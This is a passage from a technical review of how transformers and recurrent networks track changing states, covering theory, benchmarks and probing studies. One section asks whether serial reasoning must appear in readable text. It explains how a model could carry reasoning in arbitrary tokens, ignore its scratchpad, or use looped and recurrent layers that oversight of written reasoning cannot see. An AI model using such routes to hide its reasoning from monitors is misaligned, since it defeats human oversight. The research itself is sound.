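| Proportional to n | All finite automata, and more | Yes |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Yes |

The last row is Merrill and Sabharwal's result that transformers with no limit on the number of steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes this in its overview.

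Li and colleagues also proved that T steps are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates, even at fixed precision. At each step, the network looks up one gate's inputs and writes its value. The position encodings store the circuit's wiring, so each input length needs its own network.

### How many steps are necessary

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that the number of written steps a hard-attention transformer needs to compute parity grows at least in proportion to input length.

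Each head reads a single position, but every bit of the input can influence which position that is. For example, a single head can check whether a string contains a 0 by attending to a 0 if there is one.

Suppose the network has L layers and H heads and writes m tokens. The proof first fixes some of the input bits so that each vector computed from the input depends on at most c of the remaining free bits, where c doesn't grow with the input length. Fixing at most c × H × L × m more bits then determines every written token, and so the answer. If m grows more slowly than the input length, many bits are still free when the input is long enough. Flipping any one of them changes the parity but not the network's answer, so the network gets some inputs wrong.

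The same bound holds for every finite automaton whose task lies outside AC0, including the one that tracks five cups. Tasks in AC0 need no written steps.

Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of up to 500 bits while writing only every k-th running parity. This worked up to about k = 3. Writing dots instead of parities helped much less, even with many more dots than bits. The dots are only padding, so they add no depth.

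The bound doesn't apply to ordinary attention, which can average over positions and compute parity with no written steps. If its vectors may widen polynomially with n, ordinary attention can also track five cups with about n / log₂ n written steps, or about 100 for 1,000 swaps. Another theorem by Li and colleagues shows that each step of such a network can carry out any TC0 computation. There are only 10^(log₂ n), or about n^3.3, possible blocks of log₂ n swaps. The network can therefore look up the effect of a whole block and write one arrangement per block.

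### Learning to write the steps

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their constructions don't show that a transformer can learn to use written steps. Li and colleagues tested this on S5 by training some transformers to write the running product after the input, and giving others the same running products as labels at each input symbol but requiring them to answer in a single pass. Only the networks that wrote the products solved the task well. Without writing, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Both groups were trained on the same running products, so the extra labels can't explain the difference.

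Whether the skill extends to longer lists may depend on what the model writes. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, analysed gradient descent on a one-layer transformer without position encodings. They compared two kinds of task:

- In a *simply transitive* task, exactly one update leads from any given state to any other. This is true of the full arrangement of five cups.
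- In a *symmetry* task, many updates do. If the state is only the ball's place, 24 of the 120 permutations take the ball from place 2 to place 4.

They proved that training on short lists is enough to learn both simply transitive and symmetry tasks, but that the network then generalizes much further on simply transitive ones. On symmetry tasks, it generalizes only to a constant multiple of the training length. At each step, the network has to attend to the last written state and the next update, and in symmetry tasks other parts of the input draw some of the attention away.

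By this classification, a model that writes the full arrangement should generalize further than one that writes only the ball's place, even though it must track 120 states instead of five. The experiments are consistent with the theory, but the main one compares a cyclic group of six elements with S5 acting on five values, so it changes the group as well as the kind of task.

Huang and colleagues also proved that a network can learn to solve longer symmetry tasks by training on its own written steps. Each round of training doubles the length it can handle, so about ten rounds are enough to reach 1,000 updates.

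### Formats that work on longer inputs

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, reached a more pessimistic result for models with a fixed vocabulary. They asked which written traces a C-RASP program can produce, because transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on the tasks that have C-RASP programs. They proved that such traces can solve only problems in TC0. If TC0 differs from NC1, a transformer can therefore express a step-by-step solution for five cups, but the theory does not guarantee that it will learn one that works on longer lists.

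The theorem establishes only that, for an idealised learner and some rule relating test length to training length, generalization fails infinitely often, so it doesn't give a length at which a trained network must fail. It is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result because their theorem relies on a vocabulary of step labels that grows with the problem.

Kraus and colleagues identified two operations that don't carry over to longer inputs and proposed a format to avoid each.

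**Signpost tokens** help a model find a particular item in the input. Each item gets its own label, which the model repeats when it reaches that item. The model can then find the next item by matching labels instead of working out its position. During training, the labels start from a random point in their sequence, so training also covers the labels used in longer inputs.

**Value changes** help the model find the latest of several entries. In the table above, place 1 holds A, then C, then B. If the text recorded only these letters, the model would have to work out which came last. Recording "A to C" and "C to B" lets it count each letter's arrivals and departures instead. A and C have each been at place 1 and left, but B has arrived and not left, so B is there now. Attention can do this counting at any length.

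With both formats and an unlimited supply of labels, C-RASP's extension to growing vocabularies can simulate any Turing machine. The text's length is proportional to the machine's running time plus the input length.

For parity, a different layout is enough. Given 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd" and stops when it has written one more word than there are 1s. The last word is the answer, and the model never has to look up a particular bit.

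Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on inputs of up to 30 symbols and tested them on up to 60. On parity, the new layout worked on inputs up to twice the training length, while an ordinary trace failed. On S5, signposts alone worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes improved the results. These results are from the three best runs, which the researchers chose partly by their accuracy on longer inputs, so typical runs may do worse.

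The formats also helped three open language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Using numbers as signposts generally improved their written reasoning on S5. Code comments such as `# node_b: 1 -> 0` made the models more accurate when they had to give a variable's final value immediately.

### Repeating layers without writing

A *looped transformer* adds serial steps by applying the same layers several times before producing a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports earlier proofs that looping can do everything deterministic written reasoning can in the same number of steps, and strictly more when the number of steps is logarithmic. Each loop updates the vectors at all positions, whereas a written step adds one token. A looped transformer can therefore track five cups with a parallel scan in a number of loops proportional to log n, but the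 same number of written tokens is not enough unless TC0 equals NC1.

In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested looping on a version of the cup game in which five people swap coloured balls in pairs. They trained networks on 2 to 10 swaps, repeated the layers once per swap and gave feedback only on the final arrangement. An answer counted as correct only if all five balls were in the right place. Every network in the table read each swap as a single token and had no position encodings. The figures are averages over three runs.

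| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, repeated | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Seven separate layers, similar amount of computation | 28.1% | 0% |
| Four wider layers, repeated | 99.4% | 35.1% |

On 40 to 80 swaps, all the networks were close to chance. The input format mattered about as much as the looping. Adding standard position encodings reduced the repeated layer's score on 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6% to 18.0%. When each swap was a sentence of several tokens, the score was 0.3% with position encodings, and without them the network failed to learn the task even at the training lengths.

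The loops don't seem to correspond to individual swaps. In a single run of a two-layer network, using 25% more loops than swaps raised accuracy on problems with 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but using three times as many loops as swaps gave only 24.4%. Jung and colleagues suggest that the network refines its answer gradually.

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose first layers process all tokens in parallel and whose remaining layers also receive their own final output from the previous token. Despite its name, the network doesn't need to repeat layers at a single position. With four layers in the second group, a list of 256 one-token swaps produces a chain of at least 1,024 layers.

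The eight-layer networks were trained on sequences of 32 operations, each a single swap or no change. At 256 operations, the version with four layers in each group gave the correct final arrangement in 97.3% of cases, averaged over three training runs. An ordinary transformer averaged 0.85%, about the chance level of one in 120. At 512 operations, the four-layer version's average fell to 55.7%, and its accuracy varied widely between runs. Without feedback from token to token, accuracy was near chance from 64 operations onward. At 64 operations, accuracy was 100% with feedback at every token but 19.6% with feedback only every four tokens.

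The network's accuracy stayed near chance on the standard S5 task, where each symbol can be any of the 120 permutations. Both tasks have the same 120 states, but the standard task requires learning 120 updates instead of 11, and 2,000 training steps may have been too few. The feedback also slows training; in a timing test on ordinary processors, training steps were more than four times as fast without it.

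Zhang and colleagues' network may generalize further than the looped ones because it receives exactly one swap with each new token. A looped transformer processes the whole list in every round and must learn which parts to combine. The training lengths and model sizes also differ, so the scores don't prove this explanation.

### Does serial reasoning have to appear in the text?

Some AI safety researchers see an advantage in models that can do only a little serial computation in a single forward pass. Such models have to write out long chains of reasoning as text, where people can check them.

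The theory supports part of this argument. In an ordinary transformer, the final layer's result can reach the first layer of a later pass only through the token the model writes, so any chain of dependent operations longer than the number of layers must go through the text.

However, many tasks don't need a longer chain. Idealised transformers can track four cups in sequences of any length without written steps, and a scan can process 1,000 swaps of five cups in only ten rounds. Better training might also remove the need for written steps on short lists, where models such as Lee's fail for reasons other than depth.

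The text also doesn't have to be understandable. The proofs require only that the tokens determine the state, so the 120 arrangements of five cups can have arbitrary names. A single token can name any of them, since an arrangement takes only seven bits and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry more than 16. Even when the text is readable, the model may not have used it, since Liu and colleagues found that a network can ignore its scratchpad.

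The argument also depends on the architecture. Between two written tokens, a looped transformer can carry out a chain of serial steps up to its number of layers times the number of loops. Zhang and colleagues' network and linear recurrent networks such as DeltaNet pass their hidden state from token to token, so the chain can run through the whole text without being written out.

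## Testing from outside whether a model tracks the state

The steps a model writes may not be the ones it used, but its answers can still be evidence that it tracks the state if the test is designed so that a model not tracking it would answer incorrectly.

### Designing the test

A suitable test for the five cups gives the model lists of random permutations, asks for the final arrangement and checks the answer with a short program. Drawing each permutation from all 120 is better than using single swaps, because a model that misses even one permutation can then do no better than guess.

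Some test lists should be several times longer than any in training, since a network can learn a separate solution for each training length. One common protocol trains on lists of 128 permutations and tests on lists of 512. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) reports low accuracy on S5 under this protocol for every linear recurrent network it compares, even though their settings allowed negative eigenvalues. Nobody outside the company knows which lengths a commercial language model was trained on, so outside testers should try many lengths and report where accuracy starts to fall.

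Comparing groups of the same size, such as Z60, A4 × Z5 and A5, can show whether the algebra causes the difficulty. The benchmark *Tasklets* (2026) includes addition modulo 10 and A5. If a network does worse on A5, the reason could be A5's structure, or only that the network has 60 updates to learn instead of ten.

A test should score the final state separately from the average accuracy over positions. If a network is right at the first 128 of 512 positions and guesses at the rest, its average accuracy is 25.6%, but it gets the final state right only 0.8% of the time.

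Averages over different kinds of cases can mislead too. In *EnvSimBench* (2026), seven frontier models predicted how an environment would respond to actions, with reasoning enabled. They gave the right configuration in 99–100% of cases where the state stayed the same, but in 19–25% of cases where it changed. Their overall scores of 39–43.5% imply that about a quarter of the cases involved no change, so a program that always repeated the old state would score about 25%.

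A report should state the chance level, which is one in 120 for the full arrangement, or one in 60 if every update is a single swap and the model can count the swaps. The number of lists tested also matters, because a model that makes no mistakes on 300 lists could still have an error rate of about 1%.

### Why legal moves are weak evidence

Game records and driving directions usually don't include questions about the state. The state affects only which moves are legal, so researchers often check whether a model's most likely next move is legal.

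Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model which always predicts exactly the right set of legal next moves has recovered the whole task. But a model that is almost always right may still be far from recovering it. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. Suppose a model ignores the state and picks a column at random. If the board has 1,000 rows and every column is equally likely to hold any number of disks from 0 to 1,000, then 99.3% of boards have no full column, so the model's moves are nearly always legal even though it doesn't track the state.

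Testing longer continuations can reveal differences between states that a test of the next move misses. Two boards may allow the same next 20 moves before a column fills up on one and not on the other. This test applies the procedure for finding Nerode classes to a model instead of a task.

### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two measures. They count a continuation as accepted if the model assigns every token in it a probability above a threshold, which they set at 1% for the street-map test.

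*Compression* tests whether the model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. Suppose the ball starts at place 2, and each text is a list of swaps followed by a true statement of the ball's place. The lists "2–5" and "1–3, 2–5" both leave the ball at place 5, so they have the same valid continuations, such as the swap 5–1 followed by "the ball is at place 1". A model that accepts this continuation after the first list but not after the second has made a compression error.

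*Distinction* tests whether the model separates histories that lead to different states. For histories s₁ and s₂, the *boundary* is the set of shortest continuations that are valid after s₁ but not after s₂. The model has a boundary of its own, made up of the shortest continuations that it accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. There are two scores:

- Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂.
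- Precision is the share of the model's boundary that really is valid after s₁ and invalid after s₂.

When both histories lead to the same state, the true boundary is empty, so the pair's compression score is 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise. Both measures are necessary. The random Connect-4 player has perfect compression because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is zero. A model that treated every history as a separate state would score zero on compression, even if its distinction recall were high.

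Checking every continuation isn't feasible, so Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 from the model after the first history and checked whether the model also accepted them after the second. A single rejection gives that pair of histories a score of 0.

### Taxi rides and Othello

Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers from scratch on rides written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". One set of rides followed shortest paths, another followed shortest paths with simulated traffic, and the third consisted of random walks. All the transformers chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places.

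Vafa and colleagues also tested two existing Othello networks, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. The last column of the table shows how often a ride or game stayed valid when random legal moves replaced 10% of the network's choices. Without these random moves, at least 96% of each network's rides or games stayed valid.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 10% detours |
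|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Taxi, simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

The networks that did best had trained on random or synthetic sequences, which visit states that purposeful drivers and good players avoid. The scores also depended heavily on the length of the continuations. The random-walk network's compression was 1.00 when Vafa and colleagues checked only the next token, but 0.50 when they checked longer continuations.

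These 2024 results are for networks trained for a single task. The same paper also tested language models of that time on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle, but it scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall.

### What a low compression score means

The compression score is strict enough that a model that is nearly always consistent can score 0.50. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of failing, about half of all pairs would fail at least one of 30 checks.

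Training time also seems to matter. Vafa and colleagues trained for one pass over the random walks, whereas *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports a compression of 0.65 for an ordinary transformer after six passes. That transformer's legal-move score was 100%, the same as for networks with compressions of 0.32 and 0.71.

A more serious problem is that compression errors can occur even when the model has the right state. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's activations on 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The activations gave the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test. When the researchers moved the destination farther away and left the routes unchanged, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, so the score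 reflected how hard the rest of the ride was.

Vafa and colleagues had also rebuilt a street map from the network's rides. It contained impossible streets that passed over others, which they took as evidence that the network's internal map was incoherent. As a good control, they corrupted correct rides at the same error rate, and this produced a much more accurate map. But Beckmann and colleagues point out that the places in the test rides were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The network's errors clustered in these long, unfamiliar rides rather than occurring at random. The map therefore shows that the network gives inconsistent directions, but not that its knowledge of the streets is wrong.

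### StateBench

StateBench, from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026), compares the four levels of state tracking by making four versions of the same problem. The generator first writes a general-level program that swaps variables through a temporary one and sometimes assigns new constants. It then replaces the assignments to make the easier versions. Here is an example of one swap, with a = 8, b = 3 and t = 0 at the start and arithmetic modulo 100:

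| Level | First assignment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | `t = a` | `a = b` | `b = t` |
| Solvable | `t = t + 8` | `a = a + 95` | `b = b + 5` |
| Overwrite | `t = 8` | `a = 3` | `b = 8` |
| Write once | `t = 0` | `a = 8` | `b = 3` |

The first three versions end with the same values. In the write-once version, every assignment repeats the variable's initial value, so the values never change. All four versions have the same number of variables and the same number of assignments in the same places, so these factors can't explain a difference in accuracy.

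The programs have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables plus the temporary one, and between 8 and 64,000 assignments. Half have fewer than about 50 assignments, so an average over the whole benchmark would mostly reflect results on short programs. Each problem comes in six formats: code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, coloured lights, and "magic numbers" scattered through unrelated text. Each also has one correct final state and four wrong ones, so a model choosing at random would be right 20% of the time.

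### Results on StateBench

The researchers first trained networks with 275 million parameters on programs of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on programs of up to 64,000. Transformers learned the two easier levels at the training lengths. With standard rotary position encodings, they remained accurate up to about ten times those lengths, but without position encodings their accuracy fell as soon as programs exceeded the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet was perfect at every length on all levels except the general one. On the general level, it was perfect at the training lengths, and the version with negative eigenvalues worked up to about ten times those lengths. In theory that version can solve the task at every length, so its remaining errors come from what it learned in training rather than from a limit on what it can express.

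Models pretrained on ordinary text did worse. Like Olmo 3, Olmo Hybrid did well on write-once problems, reached about 90% on overwriting and was at chance on general problems at every length, even though its recurrent layers allow negative eigenvalues. These figures are for each model's best of the six formats, which makes the failure on general problems more convincing but overstates how reliable the models are on the easier ones.

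The four frontier models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) did well on the two easier levels but fell to chance on the other two at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Those inputs contain about 700 to 4,400 assignments, at the longest programs' rate of roughly 15 tokens per assignment. The models had to write the final state instead of choosing one, so chance is close to zero, not 20%, and their scores aren't directly comparable with Olmo's.

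The paper calls these systems reasoning models but gives no reasoning setting, token limit or information about tools, so the result is hard to interpret. A model that had to answer immediately would have been limited to what a single forward pass can compute, while a model with a large budget would have failed at a long but simple written calculation. A model with a code interpreter could have run the program.

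### How much real code depends on its history

To see whether the harder levels matter in practice, the researchers measured the sensitivity of StateBench problems and of Python functions from CruxEval, a test of code understanding. Sensitivity is the share of execution steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. The median was 0.08 for the two easier levels of StateBench and about 0.75 for the two harder ones. Most CruxEval functions had either very low or very high sensitivity.

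*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* concludes that understanding real code requires tracking states that can cycle. In the theory behind this, the sensitivity of aperiodic tasks grows more slowly than the input as inputs get longer. But a single short program can have high sensitivity even if nothing cycles. In `a = 4`, `b = a`, `c = b`, `print(c)`, for example, changing the value at any step changes the output. The measurements show that many of the functions depend on most of their steps, so a reader can't skip to the last assignment, but they don't show how many of the functions need counters or permutations.

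### Other reasons for failing

A model may fail because it can't read the format. Small pretrained models were nearly perfect on write-once problems written as magic numbers but close to chance on the same problems written as spreadsheet instructions. It therefore makes sense to start with lists of one or two updates in each format. If the model fails on those, longer lists can't show whether it can track a state.

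The model may also have trouble finding things in a long text. The overwriting version of a StateBench problem tests for this, because it is about as long as the general version and the model has to find the last assignment to each variable. The frontier models passed, so long inputs alone don't explain their failure on the general version, but that version requires many more look-ups. Another check is to add irrelevant text to a list of 20 swaps until it is as long as the lists the model failed on.

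Rare errors also add up. Suppose a model applies each update correctly 99.9% of the time, and no later update erases its mistakes. It would complete 4,400 updates without an error only 1.2% of the time. On the overwriting version, most errors would not affect the final state because later assignments replace the wrong values. A model with a correct method for tracking the state could therefore produce the pattern seen in the frontier models.

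The model can also run out of tokens. Writing all 17 variables after each of 4,400 assignments takes about 75,000 values. A tester should record how many answers reached the token limit, then repeat the test with a higher one. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes such a check on Qwen3-8B, which acted as an agent that had to track where files were and which were locked. Of 400 reasoning traces, 106 reached the 3,000-token limit, and only 43 of those had got stuck repeating a passage. Doubling the limit hardly changed the benefit of reasoning, which prevented 4.5 violations per 100 prompts at the original limit and 4.25 at the higher one. In another condition, the prompt included a table of every file's current state. A model that still makes mistakes with such a table is having trouble using the state rather than working it out.

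## Looking inside a network for the state

A network that gives the right arrangement for every list of swaps may have followed the swaps one by one or composed them in blocks. Researchers can't tell which from its answers, so they examine its activations. They use a probe to test whether they can read a quantity such as the ball's place from the vectors at some layer. They also use *activation patching*, replacing some vectors with those from a run on a different input and checking whether the answer changes.

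### What each algorithm would look like from inside

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* starts from four algorithms that a transformer might use and works out what both tools should find for each. The patching test uses two lists that differ only in the first permutation and so have different answers. The network reads the altered list, but after a chosen layer the researchers overwrite the vectors at positions 1 to t with those from the original list. The score is

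(D_patched − D_altered) / (D_original − D_altered),

where D is the log probability of the original list's answer minus that of the altered list's answer. A score of 1 means that the overwritten vectors were enough to restore the original answer. A score of 0 means that the effect of the first permutation had already moved past position t.

In the parallel scan of eight swaps shown earlier, the first swap reaches the final answer through position 2 after round 1, position 4 after round 2 and position 8 after round 3. Restoring the answer therefore requires overwriting the first 2 positions after round 1, the first 4 after round 2 or the first 8 after round 3. If a network instead applied one swap per layer, overwriting the first 2, 3 and then 4 positions would be enough.

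| Algorithm | Positions to overwrite after k layers | Longest list whose result a probe can read after k layers | When a probe can read the parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | k + 1 | k + 1 permutations | No earlier than the full result |
| Constant depth | 1 until the network has the answer, then all | None at first, then any length | After a few layers |
| Associative (a scan) | 2ᵏ | 2ᵏ permutations | No earlier than the full result |
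| Parity-associative | 2ᵏ, to restore everything but the parity | 2ᵏ permutations | After a few layers |

The constant-depth algorithm is the counting method for three cups. The parity-associative algorithm first counts the odd permutations to determine whether the result is odd or even, which rules out half of the arrangements. It then uses a scan to find the correct arrangement among the rest.

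The main model in the study, Pythia-160M, has only 12 layers, so high accuracy on 100 permutations is enough to rule out the step-by-step algorithm. The model could plausibly have used the constant-depth algorithm for three cups, so the internal evidence against that algorithm is more informative.

### Two mechanisms in trained networks

The researchers generated a million random sequences of 100 permutations from S3 and another million from S5. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 90% of the sequences to predict the current arrangement after every permutation, and kept the rest for analysis. Some models had already been trained to predict ordinary text, while others started from random weights.

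The trained networks fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative one. In both groups, the number of positions the patch had to cover grew exponentially with depth, and so did the length of the lists whose results a probe could read. Probing and patching gave the same classification for every network. None of the networks matched the constant-depth algorithm, even on S3.

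In the parity-associative networks, a probe could read the parity in early layers, long before it could read the full arrangement. When the researchers patched the network after those layers, it often gave an arrangement with the wrong parity, because the final position had already stored the parity of the altered list. These networks also had attention heads that focused on odd permutations. In an S3 network, the strongest such head did so at 90% of the list lengths tested, while no head in an associative S3 network did so at more than about 3%.

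For S3, the vectors for the six arrangements in a parity-associative network lay near the corners of a triangular prism. Odd arrangements formed one triangle and even arrangements the other, so each edge between the triangles paired an odd arrangement with an even one. Different networks paired them differently. The prism resembles the earlier description of each S3 permutation as rᶜxᵇ, where c gives the edge and b gives the triangle. An S5 network had a less clean structure, with four clusters that depended mostly on the position of one item.

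The mechanism affected performance on longer lists. In associative networks, accuracy on the parity and on the full arrangement fell at the same length. Parity-associative networks still got the parity right at lengths where they had started to get the arrangement wrong, and they generally performed worse on longer lists.

Changing only the order of the training data could change which mechanism a network learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative mechanisms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they were pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they weren't. Model size made little difference.

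The researchers could also influence which mechanism a network learned by training it on an intermediate task first. Networks that first learned to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative mechanism. This included pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. When networks with random weights first learned to predict the next permutation in sequences where certain permutations tended to appear together, they always went on to learn the associative mechanism. Training first on sequences of independent random permutations had no such effect.

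### Networks that know only part of the state

A network can also learn the parity but little else about the state. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained four-layer transformers from random weights on sequences of 100 updates drawn from many groups. The networks tracked the exact state for a few updates. After that, they usually still identified the class of states containing the correct one, but spread their predictions almost evenly among its members.

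| Updates | What the network still knew | States left to choose from | Accuracy when the class was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cups, even permutations | How the three ways of pairing the places had rotated | 4 | 25.0% |
| Four cups, all permutations | The parity | 12 | 8.3% |
| Five cups, all permutations | The parity | 60 | 1.7% |
| Five cups, even permutations | Nothing | 60 | 1.7% |

The commutator subgroup explains these classes. Exchanging two neighbouring updates multiplies the product by an element of that subgroup, so a network that uses which updates occurred but not their order can identify the product only up to such an element. If the updates can be any permutations of five cups, the network can still determine the product's parity. If only even permutations are allowed, it can't narrow down the product at all, because the even permutations of five cups are their own commutator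 subgroup. Zhang and Li proved that the accuracy of the best order-blind predictor approaches one divided by the size of the commutator subgroup as sequences get longer. They also shuffled the earlier updates and found that the networks' outputs hardly changed at these positions.

Longer training helped little. After five million training steps on four cups, one network tracked the exact arrangement for only nine permutations. Limited depth may be part of the reason, since a four-layer scan covers 16 permutations.

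*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin et al., 2026) proved that two-layer networks that start from tiny weights learn a group in separate algebraic parts, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded. Zhang and Li built a task in which this theory gives a three-position counter and S3 the same priority, but their transformers learned the counter and only the parity of the S3 part. The theory therefore does not seem to explain why parity comes first.

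### A state that a recurrent network carries forward

Zhang and Li also trained six recurrent networks (three LSTMs and three GRUs) on even permutations of five cups. Partway through training, all six were right about one third of the time. They had learned to track two of the cups, which can occupy 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs of places. Since every permutation was even, the other three cups could then be in only three possible orders, and the networks chose among those at chance level.

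To test whether the networks used this information, Zhang and Li copied part of the hidden state from one run into another in the middle of a list. The second run continued with its own remaining permutations. If the copied part held the places of the two cups, the predictions should follow those places as the later permutations moved them. They did so 90.0–99.9% of the time over the next 50 positions. Copying three directions of the hidden state was enough in four of the networks, and copying seven was enough in the other two. When Zhang and Li copied everything except those directions, the predictions mostly followed the original places.

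In the four networks with three directions, the average vectors for the 20 pairs of places lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and each permutation acted as a rotation. The 60 rotations of a dodecahedron form the same group as the even permutations of five objects, so this is a natural way to store the pairs in three numbers. Individual hidden vectors varied around the averages and followed the rotations less closely.

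Zhang and Li never found this kind of partial state in standard transformers. A scan couldn't use it, because a scan must record what each block of permutations does to every place. A network that works step by step can follow two cups by applying each permutation only to their current places. This argument assumes that the scan summarizes each block exactly, and Zhang and Li present the difference between the architectures as an observation, not a proven limit.

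### Pretrained models on the box task

Tang and colleagues studied language models that had no special training on state tracking. They used a version of Kim and Schuster's box task, with prompts that ended in a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". At the last word, they trained probes to answer two kinds of question:

- Global probes had to say which box, if any, held a given object.
- Local probes had to say whether a given object was in the box that the prompt asked about.

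On objects that the prompt mentioned, the global probes for CodeLlama-13B stayed below 0.3 accuracy, with chance at about 0.12. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, with chance at 0.5. The global probes got about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect accuracy, and the local probes got about four fifths of the way. Even the local probes were less reliable than their accuracy suggests, because most mentioned objects are not in the box being probed. They detected 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they marked as present were actually there.

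Tang and colleagues also probed for the state at the box numbers within each operation, where a model that updated the boxes as it read would be expected to store it. The probes did much worse there. The contents of the box after earlier operations also did not appear in earlier layers, although they would if the model applied one operation per layer. The researchers conclude that the models gather the relevant operations in parallel at the last word, once the prompt has revealed which box matters. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this general strategy as turning state tracking into retrieval from the text.

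Removal worked in an unexpected way. The models marked the removed object at the place where the instruction named it, and this "remove tag" made the object less likely in every box. In the original test each object existed only once and instructions removed it only from the box that held it, so this shortcut never caused an error. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would cause errors in three other situations, and measured how often the models wrongly left the object out:

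| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the instruction removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| One instruction removes a peach, and a later one puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at a single layer brought the object back in 59–74% of the failures in the first two situations. It worked less well in the third, where the model also has to account for the order of the instructions. The larger model rarely failed there, which suggests it had another way of handling a reintroduced object.

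### Why the two studies differ

The permutation networks had to output the complete arrangement after every update, so training rewarded them for computing it throughout the list. A model trained on ordinary text gets no such reward, and its prompt doesn't show which box matters until the end.

The box instructions name each object, so the model can find the relevant mentions directly, while permutations name no objects, so the network has to compose them. Tang and colleagues think this is the main reason for the difference. Their models were also much less accurate. In the format used for the probes, CodeLlama gave the exact contents of a non-empty box at most 28.5% of the time, depending on the number of operations. The missing global state may therefore partly reflect a failure to solve the task, not only a different way of solving it.

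The two studies differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, provide some evidence about one of them, whether the instruction names the objects. They gave Gemma and Llama models prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, followed by an instruction to swap the contents of R and S. The instruction doesn't name the objects, yet the models didn't update their record of the boxes' contents when they read it. When asked about Box R, they redirected the search to Box S and retrieved the sock from its original mention.

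In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of these questions right, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. The findings held when Oh and Demberg added more boxes and an irrelevant swap. But one relevant swap needs only one redirection, so the result doesn't show what the models would do with a long chain of unnamed swaps.

### What probes and interventions can establish

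A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain certain information, but the network may not use it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) makes this distinction for networks trained on brackets, where a probe can read the nesting depth even though attention goes directly to the matching opening bracket.

Researchers often test whether a network uses a state by deleting the direction that a probe reads and measuring the drop in the network's accuracy. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this test can mislead. Suppose a vector stores the parity twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the parity from the second. If the network also reads the second number, its answers don't change, even though it still depends on the parity.

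Jiang found such copies in networks trained on parity, S3 and nesting depth. In one Mamba network, a new probe decoded the parity with an accuracy of 0.988 after the deletion, compared with 0.987 before. Jiang then deleted one direction after another until no linear probe did better than chance. This made two pretrained models lose 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions made them lose less than 3%.

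Tang and colleagues found that erasing the remove tag at the object's name changed the answer, but erasing it at the box number did not. The lack of an effect is weaker evidence, because a copy of the information may have survived. They also predicted certain failures and then observed them, which independently supports the global tag.

Patching shows what a particular network uses, but another network might solve the task without it. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), transformers that had learned to compute parity with written steps fell to chance when the researchers erased those steps. Yet 15 of 18 transformers trained with a label at every symbol instead of written steps solved the same task.

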